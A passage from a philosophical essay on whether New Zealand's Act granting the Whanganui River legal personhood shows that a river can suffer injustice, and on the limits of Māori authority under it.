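Whanganui Iwi might reject the choice between the river and the relationship, since another of the four values is "I am the River and the River is me". From 1938 to 1962 they fought for the river in the courts, where they had to claim title to the riverbed in the terms of English law, although they regarded the river as an indivisible whole. This is a clear case of what Fraser calls cultural domination, and the Act partly corrects it by adopting their description of the river. But the New Zealand Parliament could make the river a legal person without agreeing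 on what a river is, just as courts could treat ships as liable without thinking that ships had minds. So although the Act is good evidence that a law can give a river standing, it is only weak evidence that a river can suffer injustice.

The Act also leaves much of the power with those who already held it. Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, argues that it will remain a "bicultural compromise" unless it becomes a way for Māori to exercise real authority over ancestral lands and waters. For the dam, real authority would presumably include a right to refuse the use of the water as well as the riverbed. Such a right would meet the demand for self-determination much better than a seat on a committee. But it would protect the river only as long as the iwi chose to refuse, so there would still be reason to keep representatives whose duty is to the river.
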